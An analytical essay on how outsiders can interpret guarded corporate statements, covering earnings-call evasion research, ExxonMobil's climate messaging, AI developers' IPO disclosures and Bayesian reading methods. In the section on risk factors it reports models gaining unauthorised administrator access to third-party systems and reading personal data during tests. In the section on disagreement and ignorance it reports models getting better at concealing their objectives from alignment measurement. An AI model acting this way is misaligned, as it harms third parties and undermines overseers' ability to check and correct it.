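Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking (2023), in *Let Me Get Back to You*, used machine learning to identify 1,364 three-word phrases that signal a non-answer. According to a press release (Wöbbeking, *Analysis of earnings calls*), they applied the method to about 1.2 million answers given from 2002 to 2019 by managers of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When managers gave more non-answers, share returns tended to be lower and implied volatility higher. Implied volatility is how much option prices suggest investors expect the share price to move. The press release concludes that managers who withhold answers harm their own companies. That may be so, but a company's problems could also cause both the evasive answers and the lower returns.

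A fall in the share price shows that investors drew an unfavourable inference, but not that they were right. To test that, researchers need to know what happened afterwards. The price should stay down if investors were right on average and recover if they overreacted.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns*, made this comparison for a subtler kind of guardedness, the passive voice. An executive who says "The forecast was revised" avoids saying who revised it. The study covered the question-and-answer sessions of 105,642 American earnings calls from 2008 to 2024. Among companies whose earnings had most exceeded expectations, shares rose by 4.38% on average when the session contained the fewest passive sentences and by 2.74% when it contained the most. Tao and colleagues report that this difference disappeared over the next quarter, so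 investors seem to have been wrong to value companies less when their executives used the passive voice.

Investors made the reverse mistake after disappointing results, when passive language had no effect on the share price that day but was followed by lower returns over roughly the next 60 trading days. The statistical evidence for both later effects is fairly weak. Passive language is also more common during recessions, when many executives are simply describing things that happened to their companies.

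Investors also seem to overlook guardedness that doesn't show in the wording of an answer, such as a company's choice of which analysts get to ask questions. *Playing Favorites* (Cohen, Lou and Malloy, 2013) found that companies that disproportionately called on analysts with favourable views of them later had more disappointing earnings and more often had to correct their accounts. According to the paper's 2016 revision, an investor who had bet against these companies and on others would have earned up to 1.49% a month more than expected. The figure was 1.01% in an early draft, so its exact size is uncertain. If other investors had already understood what the choice of questioners implied, there should have been little profit to make.

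Stock analysts might interpret non-answers better than ordinary investors do, because they ask the questions and know the companies well. Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025), in *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, tested this with 4,284 calls by 268 S&P 500 companies between 2019 and 2024. Analysts who hear a non-answer should lower their forecasts and become more accurate if it clearly signals bad news, but become less accurate and disagree more if it could mean many things.

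The results fitted the second prediction better. Forecasts made after a call with the average number of non-answers (1.4) had errors about 11% larger than forecasts made after a call with none, and they differed from one another about 6% more. Direct refusals without an explanation accounted for most of the effect. Liang and Carrasco Kind also report that share prices were more volatile in the 60 days after calls with more non-answers. They compared each company with itself over time. But a company's business can become harder to predict from one quarter to the next, which would produce more non-answers and worse forecasts even if analysts interpreted every non-answer perfectly.

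None of these outcomes directly tests what executives believed. When a company's earnings disappoint after an evasive call, the executives may have been hiding what they expected, or they may have avoided the question because they didn't know the answer.

### Language models as detectors of evasion

Language models can catch evasions that a list of phrases would miss, such as Adobe's change of subject. Several teams have built sets of labelled answers to measure how well the models do this. The table compares people's agreement with one another, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), with the best program's macro-F1. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises both misses and false alarms, and gives every category equal weight.

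| What the labels distinguish | Source of the answers | Human agreement | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, intermediate or fully evasive | Earnings calls | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Clear reply, ambivalent reply or clear non-reply | White House interviews | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Nine types of reply and evasion | White House interviews | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The earnings-call figures come from *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026), which drew on 22.7 million questions and answers and used language models to label 84,000 of them for training. People labelled a separate test set of 1,000. A second person relabelled 100 of those and agreed on 89, and 10 of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate category. Ma and colleagues first tried five levels of evasiveness, but agreement was below 0.5, so they used three.

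Their small model scored about the same as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the leading models at the time. Newer models may do better. But about a third of the small model's errors were on answers that most of the other top models also got wrong, and people would probably disagree about many of those answers too.

The small model's most common mistake, which is relevant to anyone who interprets hedges, was to treat direct answers as partly evasive because they contained cautious wording. One executive, asked whether something was still expected to happen, replied, "We do expect it to occur soon". Human labellers counted this as a direct answer, but the model didn't. The reported errors imply that it misjudged nearly a quarter of the direct answers in this way. The test set contained equal numbers of each category, whereas most answers in real calls are direct. If 80 of 100 answers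 in a call were direct, the model would wrongly mark about 19 of them as partly evasive.

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition that produced the White House figures. According to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an account of one team's entry, the data consist of 3,756 questions and answers from 287 interviews between 2006 and 2023. The competition counted a program's label as correct if it matched any of the human labels, which helps explain how programs could score well where people often disagreed. Judging whether a politician had answered was much easier for both people and programs than identifying the kind of evasion.

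Language models can also disagree about which exchanges contain non-answers. Liang and Carrasco Kind used identical instructions to have GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 read 107,564 exchanges between analysts and managers. GPT-4 found non-answers in 15,645 exchanges and Llama in 12,689, but both models found them in only 9,422. When the researchers repeated the test 100 times on a sample of 100 exchanges, GPT-4 matched its original classification 76% of the time and Llama 69%. A researcher who used one model once could easily mistake its quirks for a pattern in executives' behaviour.

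Even a perfect detector would show only that an executive had not answered. Explaining why requires knowing what the executive knew and what they risked by answering. Liang and Carrasco Kind used the models to sort non-answers by the reason given, and GPT-4 put the largest group, 6,895, under lack of information. But an executive who says "I don't have that number" may have it, and the transcript wouldn't show that. The models' classifications of the stated reasons also differed. GPT-4 counted 4,465 promises to return to the question later, about seven times as many as Llama did.

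Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to me*, tested whether evasiveness on 1,039 calls predicted that the company would notify the regulator of a late financial report within two years, as happened after 212 of the calls. A language model applied 45 yes-or-no checks to exchanges from each call, such as whether the manager gave a number or claimed to be unable to disclose it. Given one call that preceded a late report and one that didn't, the checks ranked the first as riskier 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a poor result for such a detailed checklist, though better transcripts might improve it, since the model worked from automatic captions and saw at most eight exchanges per call.

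A second model, which used the sound of the calls, ranked the pair correctly 85% to 90% of the time. Chen and Zhang attribute this to the way managers answer under pressure. But call length alone ranked the pair correctly 71% of the time, which suggests that the two groups of calls also differed in ordinary ways that may explain the result. For example, small companies may hold shorter calls, use worse phone lines and file late more often. Chen and Zhang found that the effect vanished when they swapped the audio between calls, but swapping would also remove any clue from a bad line.

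### ExxonMobil's public doubt and private projections

Outsiders can compare ExxonMobil's public statements with its internal records. In 2015 journalists published documents showing that Exxon had studied global warming since the 1970s. The company denied hiding anything and invited people to read the documents and decide for themselves.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) examined 187 documents from 1977 to 2014, including internal papers, scientific articles by company staff, and advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion pieces) in the *New York Times*. By their count, 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed articles acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. In 1997, for example, Mobil told readers the science was "too uncertain"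 to justify a plan that could damage economies.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the company scientists' forecasts with the temperatures that followed. Between 1977 and 2003, the scientists projected average warming of about 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Depending on the test, 63% to 83% of their projections were accurate, which made them about as accurate as those of independent academic and government scientists.

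The public doubt could be consistent with the private estimates because "uncertain" can refer to different things. In a 1982 letter, the Exxon research manager Roger Cohen described a scientific consensus that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The top of that range is three times the bottom, so someone could honestly call the amount of warming uncertain even though the lowest estimate was still substantial. An AI developer could likewise truthfully call the size of a risk uncertain while privately believing that even the lowest plausible estimate is alarming.

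ExxonMobil rejected both studies. In a comment published in 2020, its vice president Vijay Swarup objected that Supran and Oreskes had combined Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. The objection is serious because many of the advertorials were Mobil's and most of the early internal documents were Exxon's, and Mobil's copywriters couldn't have knowingly contradicted Exxon memos they had never seen. Supran and Oreskes responded by analysing the companies separately and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public. After the 2023 study, a spokesman said that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and the company cited a 2019 New York judgment in its favour. That case concerned what ExxonMobil had told investors about the future costs of climate regulation, not whether its advertisements matched its science.

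It is harder to say what Exxon's leaders believed, because scientists wrote most of the projections. One scientist, James Black, briefed the company's management committee on global warming in 1977, so senior executives had heard the argument, but that doesn't prove it convinced them.

An outsider in 1997 could not have inferred the private projections from the advertorials, because a company whose scientists were undecided, or one that had never studied the subject, might have published the same text. The better evidence was in scientific journals, where Exxon's researchers had been publishing since the early 1980s. Researchers chose to study ExxonMobil because its documents had come out and looked damaging, so we can't use the case to estimate how often a company's public doubt conceals private confidence.

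## Why else would an AI developer be guarded?

ExxonMobil's advertisements might have read the same if its scientists had been undecided about climate change. Guarded statements from AI developers are similarly hard to interpret, because a company can have reasons for careful wording unrelated to how dangerous it thinks its models are. These reasons tend to affect different subjects and leave different traces, so an outsider can sometimes tell them apart.

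### Rivals and attackers

Developers hide good news as well as bad from competitors. When Anthropic prepared to go public in 2026, it told some of its 22 underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) to put no more than four people each on the deal. It shared its filings through a system that logged every page viewed and watermarked each copy, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams, Six-Month Rival Bans* (Faisal, 2026). It also barred bankers from working for OpenAI for six months, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic was going to publish much of this material anyway, so the precautions are weak evidence that it contained anything damaging.

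If rivalry is the cause, the gaps should fall on things a competitor could use, such as training methods or computing power, and they should appear whether the news is good or bad. Rivalry is a poor explanation for vagueness about whether a safeguard failed, unless describing the failure would give away how the model works. (Ding's model adds an exception, since a public warning about a hazard can lead rivals to infer progress.)

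Developers also withhold details that would help attackers. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of them. The researchers stated the finding plainly, but gave some of the data and code to a non-profit that vets people who ask for it. We would expect a company worried about misuse to publish its conclusion, say what it has withheld and let trusted readers see the rest, as Microsoft did. If a developer is vague about the conclusion too, security is a weaker explanation.

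Anthropic's November 2025 report on a cyber-espionage campaign is harder to classify. Anthropic wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and that Anthropic had notified those affected and worked with the authorities. It didn't name the targets or publish the technical traces defenders normally use to look for the same attacker. Some security researchers doubted the account because these traces were missing. Protecting victims explains the missing names well but the missing traces less well, because publishing traces usually helps defenders.

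### Lawsuits

A company facing a lawsuit knows the other side's lawyers will quote whatever it publishes. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its court response that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and filed the transcripts under seal, saying it wanted to limit how much sensitive evidence it cited in public. An outsider can't tell from the sealing alone whether the transcripts help OpenAI's case.

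Guardedness caused by a lawsuit should begin around the time of the suit and mostly concern its subject. But a lawsuit can also prompt a company to be more open. On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Copyright suits probably help explain why developers describe their training data so vaguely, but protecting trade secrets would explain it equally well. OpenAI has used nearly the same sentence in several system cards, listing publicly available information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and trainers. Readers learn little when that sentence reappears in a new card, so a change in its wording would deserve more attention.

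### Half-truths and pure omissions

Securities law gives companies a reason to prefer silence to a short, incomplete answer. The US Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that rented out storage tanks, many of them for a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a strict limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had committed fraud by staying silent about a trend that disclosure rules required it to discuss.

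The justices unanimously held that a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b), a central rule against securities fraud, can rest on a half-truth but not on a pure omission. A pure omission is when a company says nothing on a subject, and a half-truth is a statement that is accurate but misleading because of what it leaves out. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared the first to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and the second to the child telling them he had dessert.

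Suppose a developer knows that one of its safeguards failed for a month. If it publishes nothing about the safeguard, investors can't sue over the silence under this rule. If it writes that the safeguard "blocked 99% of attacks in testing", they may have a case, because the accurate figure could mislead them about what happened in actual use. A cautious lawyer would probably delete the sentence or heavily qualify it. Either choice looks evasive, and the lawyer might give the same advice if the failure had been trivial.

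The law is stricter about the registration statement (Form S-1) that a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The table compares the two rules, which both cover only facts that would matter to a reasonable investor.

| Where the company speaks or stays silent | False statement or half-truth | Pure omission |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (Section 11 of the Securities Act) | Company is liable even for an honest mistake | Company is liable if the rules required it to disclose the fact |
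| Other public statements (private suits under Rule 10b-5(b)) | Company is liable if it acted knowingly or recklessly | Investors can't sue |

Silence about a serious problem is more informative in an S-1 than in a launch post, because investors can sue for their losses if the company leaves out a fact the rules require. When an S-1 doesn't mention a problem, a reader has some reason to infer that the company either didn't know of it or didn't think it important to investors.

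Statements of belief are also more credible in a registration statement. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a filing isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. So a company takes a legal risk if it writes "we believe" in an S-1 when nobody at the company believes it, or when it has ignored strong evidence to the contrary. That risk also gives it a reason to list every uncertainty behind the belief, which can make the passage sound less confident than its writers are.

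### Talking while selling shares

A company preparing to sell shares must also avoid promoting them too early. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* describes how this affected Anthropic. Its writer used to work in equities at investment banks but isn't a lawyer, and has invested in Anthropic. Until the company files publicly, it may not make offers, and the law defines an offer so broadly that publicity meant to interest investors can count as one. After the public filing, it can circulate a preliminary prospectus and meet investors. Normal disclosure rules return 25 days after trading begins.

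On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It said this gave it "the option to go public" and cited Rule 135, which allows a bare announcement of a planned offering. A reader could have mistaken the stiff wording for reluctance. On 17 August the company disclosed that its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, but gave no forecast or valuation. Financial Samurai attributes this to rules that let companies release ordinary factual information about their business.

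The Information notes that managers usually avoid interviews in this period. Shortly before Google sold shares in 2004, *Playboy* published an interview it had conducted with the founders months earlier, and the company's lawyers and bankers panicked. Google then added the interview to its prospectus.

A company in a quiet period should therefore stay silent about forecasts, valuation and the offering, then release a great deal of information at once when it files publicly. It should still be able to discuss safety in general. Anthropic published an essay on pausing AI development three days after submitting its draft, and its long risk report in August. So the quiet period doesn't explain well the gap Casar complained of in Anthropic's reply to him, although lawyers may have wanted the reply to match what the company would later tell investors.

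### Why the risk factors are so broad

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the risk factors section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its safety measures might not keep pace with its models' abilities. Mills calls the disclosure unusually candid.

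The length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence of candour. American rules require a company to discuss whatever makes its shares a risky investment. Investors may sue if it leaves out a risk that later materialises, while adding a warning does it almost no harm and may help in court. Lawyers therefore include dangers that managers think unlikely. (Congress gave special protection to forecasts that come with proper warnings but excluded initial public offerings, so a company going public relies on a similar doctrine that judges developed.) The comparison with Meta is also dated, because its filing is from 2012. Anthropic's section is about 4.5 times as long as Meta's but only 1.4 times as long as the 50,400-word section from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company founded in 2021.

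The warning about human extinction in Anthropic's prospectus is harder to attribute to legal habit, since Mills found no other company in modern history that had gone to such existential extremes. But Anthropic had little choice by then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Omitting the subject from the prospectus would have invited lawsuits. As with the Fed's surprises, readers had already seen most of the evidence.

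Investors, at least, don't seem to have been put off by the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. Investors may have already known about the warnings or dismissed them as routine.

A reader can learn more from the tense of a warning than from the number of warnings. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed, although its staff had allegedly found a flaw that exposed users' data. The court accepted that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible after it has occurred. Companies therefore have a strong reason to disclose things that have happened. Anthropic's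 statements about what it had observed in tests are much more informative than statements about what AI "could" do. It wrote that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks.

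An IPO filing is meant for investors, so the fact that Anthropic wrote little in its filing about the risks to everyone else shows very little about how seriously it takes harm to other people. Chakravorti (2026) objects to this omission in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. The objection is reasonable as a complaint about what the law requires.

Outsiders can also study how the wording developed. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publicly file its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Readers can then compare the versions, as Doh and colleagues did with the Fed's drafts. The regulator also publishes its correspondence with the company about the drafts, normally no sooner than 20 business days after its review ends. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO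 change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so those letters should start to appear in late December. They may show which wording the regulator asked for and which the company chose.

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares by September, when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named Cooley and Wachtell as the law firms working on its offering documents. If OpenAI's lawyers used similar language about extinction in its prospectus, the language in Anthropic's would be weaker evidence of anything particular to Anthropic.

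### Who approves the words

Vetting can remove a subject from a developer's public statements entirely, so outsiders have no guarded wording to interpret. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, that the company had tightened its review of research papers. Researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and had to wait six months to publish "strategic" papers on generative AI. One current employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked research showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals.

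The same employee also said DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation against OpenAI. If both accounts are right, an unpublished DeepMind paper could have contained bad news about either company's model. DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies in ways that preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it gave other companies time to fix the flaws before it published.

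At OpenAI the dispute has been about economic research. *WIRED* reported in December 2025, citing four people, that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September, had written to colleagues about a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should discuss hard subjects but, as the leading developer, also had to take responsibility for solutions. A spokesman said the economics team did rigorous work, including on where disruption might arise.

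Outsiders can't tell from either side's account what the unpublished research would have shown. The staff who spoke to reporters were probably more dissatisfied than average, and the companies had reason to defend themselves. Still, both reports are a reason not to treat a developer's published papers as a fair sample of what its researchers have found.

Contracts can also keep people quiet after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After *Vox* reported on the agreements that May, the company apologised and released former staff from them. Anthropic acknowledged soon afterwards that it had put similar terms in some severance agreements, and said it wouldn't enforce them. An outsider who had counted critical statements by former employees before then would have underestimated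 how many critics there were. If such agreements cause a silence, several people should begin to speak soon after a company lifts them.

Anthropic's staff now speak quite freely, so comparing their statements with the company's vetted ones can show what vetting removes. In early September 2026, a researcher named Coxon resigned from the company with a public warning. According to The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the warning. Using "we" for the company, Hubinger wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger personally put the probability above 10% within the decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. About seven weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization",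 but it left out any probability or time limit and did not name anyone who holds the belief.

### Disagreement and ignorance

The phrase "within our organization" could also come from disagreement among staff. Those who think extinction is likely and those who think the idea is far-fetched can both accept that some of their colleagues are worried. A compromise like this would probably attribute beliefs to unnamed people or join two claims that seem to conflict. It may also leave parts of a document inconsistent with each other, though a drafting error can do the same. Hubinger's "we", by contrast, may include people who wouldn't have chosen those words.

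Sometimes a company is vague because it doesn't know. Anthropic warns that it may not identify a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred", which is a fairly direct admission of ignorance. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, instead accuses the company's lawyers of "weasel-wording" in that passage. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives.

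A developer that is guarded because it doesn't know the answer can usually name the measurement it lacks, whereas one hiding a settled belief would have less reason to tell readers what evidence would resolve the question. A developer that doesn't know should also be as unsure about reassuring conclusions as about worrying ones, and its wording should change when new results arrive, as OpenAI's did between its August and September posts about Astra.

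### One post, three suspicions

Even if an outsider has ruled out all these explanations and is confident that a developer is concealing what it thinks, they don't know whether the truth is more or less alarming than the statement. Anthropic's essay of 4 June, *When AI Builds Itself*, is an example. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, published later that month, quotes the essay as favouring "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a colleague soon published a post with similar language about international coordination. Critics have drawn incompatible conclusions from statements like these.

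Some readers suspect that the people in charge think the situation is worse than they can comfortably say. If so, internal documents should express more worry than public ones. Hubinger's post is the best evidence for this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice in its prospectus, and concludes that the company is downplaying the danger "quite a lot". But Amodei and Hubinger stated their estimates in public, so most of the alarm isn't hidden. Anthropic could reasonably say that it has been warning people for years and that its prospectus is a more formal document.

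Other readers think the alarm is promotional and conceals weakness. If so, internal documents should describe the models as less impressive than the public statements do. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions the long-standing charge that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", making its products sound powerful by calling them dangerous. The timing gives the charge some support, because the essay came three days after the draft S-1, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also notes. In the essay, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, a flattering figure that outsiders could not easily check. The missing technical traces in the 2025 espionage report also fit this reading.

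When a White House adviser made a related accusation in October 2025, Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to speak honestly about both risks and benefits. The company's actions are better evidence than his assurance. It repeated its warnings in an S-1, where overstating what its models can do could make it liable, and it described specific intrusions by those models.

People can also be wrong to suspect that a company is hiding weakness when it omits financial results. Some accused Anthropic of deliberately leaving its third-quarter results out of the S-1. Growth had slowed, though revenue still rose 45% in three months. But Mowshowitz points out that the company filed 26 days after the quarter ended, which was probably too soon to prepare full statements, and that readers could work out the results in other ways.

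ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, argues that developers are deliberately vague so that people who fear AI and people who want it developed faster will each hear something they like. If so, the wording may not reflect any particular private belief about risk, and we should expect it to change with the audience.

ControlAI's best evidence concerns OpenAI. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important, but by 2025 the company warned that regulation would weaken America's advantage over China. In spring 2026 it endorsed Illinois state bills, including one that would largely shield it from liability. ControlAI also cites a CNN interview with Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down or pause, Clark began by saying that the company had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building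 it".

Anthropic has strong reasons to avoid offending people on either side. It warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). In August a federal court had already found that the government retaliated against the company in their dispute over military uses of its models, although an appeals court upheld a related measure in September.

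But a motive doesn't show that the vagueness was deliberate, and OpenAI's shifts over three years could also reflect changes of mind or of political circumstances. Anthropic says a slowdown would help only if its global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce it. That position is conditional but consistent, and it would explain why the company was considering a new release to counter OpenAI shortly after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported in September.

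Anthropic's S-1 allows a small test of whether the company tells investors and the public different things, because investors are the audience least likely to welcome a pause. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would accept outside evaluators even if other developers didn't, but that the rest of its plan for pacing development had to apply across the industry. It had given the public essentially the same condition in June, so its message seems to have been consistent on this point at least.

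## How much should one guarded passage change an outsider's estimate?

After listing the reasons a developer might be guarded, an outsider still has to decide how much a particular passage should change their estimate. CIA analysts had the same problem with public statements from the Middle East in the mid-1970s, and Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how they calculated the effect of such statements. In one example, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says on the radio that the country's economic situation is one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges that there is a 99% chance the minister would say this if an attack was coming, and an 80% chance he would say it if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the estimate rises only to 12%.

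Schweitzer admits that such figures are educated guesses, but to produce them the analyst has to consider how often a speaker with nothing to hide would say the same thing.

### A reading procedure

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected advice he had written for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. Combined with Bayes' rule, it suggests a procedure for reading a developer's statement:

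1. Before opening the document, write down a hypothesis about what the company privately believes and how probable it is.
2. Collect the company's past wording on the topic.
3. Find what changed, including changes that look reassuring.
4. List the other causes that could have produced the change.
5. Estimate how probable the new wording is if the hypothesis is true, and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.
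6. Look for a sign that would be common under one cause and rare under the others.
7. Record a forecast, with a date, that events could prove wrong.

The starting estimate should account for recent public news. Otherwise the outsider will credit the passage with information that everyone already had, as some economists did with the Fed's surprises.

Estimating both probabilities is the least natural part. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer writes that most analysts pick the answer they suspect, check that the evidence fits it and look no further. He compares much of that evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have.

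### A dropped sentence

Suppose a developer wrote in each of its earlier system cards that its tests had found no dangerous capability, but left that sentence out of the new one. Before the new card came out, an outsider thought there was a 10% chance that the company's decision-makers privately believed the new model had crossed a danger threshold.

The outsider estimates a 60% chance that the company would drop the sentence if its decision-makers held that belief, and a 15% chance if they didn't. Decision-makers who held the belief might still keep the sentence by defining "dangerous" narrowly, and those who didn't might drop it because a lawyer disliked such a flat assurance.

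If 1,000 companies were in this position, 100 would hold the belief, and 60 of those would drop the sentence. Of the other 900, 135 would drop it. So 60 of the 195 companies that drop the sentence, or 31%, would hold the belief. The omission therefore raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to 31%, but the company still probably doesn't hold the belief.

Heuer advises analysts to check how far a conclusion depends on a few critical items. Here the estimate depends most on the 15%. Cutting it to 5% would raise the estimate to 57%, and doubling it to 30% would lower the estimate to 18%. Raising the 60% to 90% would raise the estimate only to 40%. Outsiders should therefore spend less time imagining what a worried company would do and more time finding out how often companies drop standing sentences for routine reasons.

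An outsider can easily check whether the developer shortened all its cards that quarter. If it did, it would probably have cut the sentence whatever it believed. The probabilities might then be 80% and 60%, and the estimate only 13%.

If the other cards are as long as before, the estimate should rise. Suppose the outsider had allowed a one-in-five chance that the company was shortening everything, whatever it believed. The original 60% and 15% were then averages over both possibilities. For a company that shortened nothing else, the probabilities are 55% and 3.75%.

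| What the outsider finds | Probability if the company holds the belief | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence dropped, other cards not checked | 60% | 15% | 4 | 31% |
| Sentence dropped, all cards shortened | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% |
| Sentence dropped, other cards not shortened | 55% | 3.75% | 15 | 62% |
| Sentence kept, other cards not checked | 40% | 85% | 0.5 | 5% |

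Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a similar problem with warnings of war. "No invasion" can mean that a big country will leave its small neighbour alone, or that it will apply every pressure short of invading. After weeks of threats, only the second is still plausible, and a country applying that much pressure would also move troops to the border. An analyst at the time could therefore reasonably give the troop movements a likelihood ratio of about 1, even though after an invasion they would look like an obvious warning.

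The outsider still needs a forecast. Suppose a company that held the belief would have a 50% chance of announcing within a year, as new evidence came in, that the model had crossed the threshold, and a company that didn't hold it would have a 5% chance. If the outsider puts the probability that the company holds the belief at 31%, the probability of an announcement is about 19%. One outcome can't show whether 19% was a good forecast, but if the outsider makes 50 such forecasts and 25 of the announcements happen, the outsider has been too trusting.

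### Sentences meant to disappear

An American company that receives a secret government demand for user data, such as a National Security Letter, may be forbidden to mention it. Some internet companies have therefore regularly stated that they had received no such demands, planning to remove the statement if that changed. This is called a warrant canary. Techdirt's *Reddit's Warrant Canary On National Security Letters… Disappears* (2016) reproduces one from Reddit's transparency report for 2014, in which the company also wrote that it would try to tell the public if it ever received such a demand. The statement was missing from the next report.

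Warrant canaries were hard to interpret, even though removing one is meant to be a signal. EFF, a digital-rights group, helped run a project that was tracking almost 70 of them when it ended. Some canaries disappeared and came back unchanged, some companies updated theirs weeks late, and other canaries disappeared along with the whole website. These changes caused "numerous false alarms". Pinterest was a clearer case. It stopped reporting 0 national security requests and began reporting "0-249", the lowest band that the law offers to companies that have received one. EFF thought this strongly implied that Pinterest had received a request, because a company with none could have kept reporting 0.

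A developer that writes an ordinary sentence in a system card hasn't promised that leaving it out of a later one will mean anything, so we should expect dropped sentences to cause even more false alarms than warrant canaries did.

### How outsiders go wrong

A company that dropped the sentence has a 31% chance of having something to hide, even though a company with something to hide would drop it 60% of the time. Using the 60% figure as the estimate ignores how rare it is for a company to have something to hide.

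*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) gives a medical example. Of women aged 40 who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. A woman with a positive result therefore has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but in one study 95 out of 100 physicians gave an answer roughly ten times as high.

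Mandel taught 43 intelligence analysts to draw trees of whole numbers, like the 1,000 imaginary companies, and their answers moved closer to what Bayes' rule gives. He tested the same people immediately before and after the lesson, without a comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Earlier experiments by other researchers suggest that the skill lasts. People who learned with such diagrams still did as well five weeks to three months later, while those who learned the formula had forgotten much of it.

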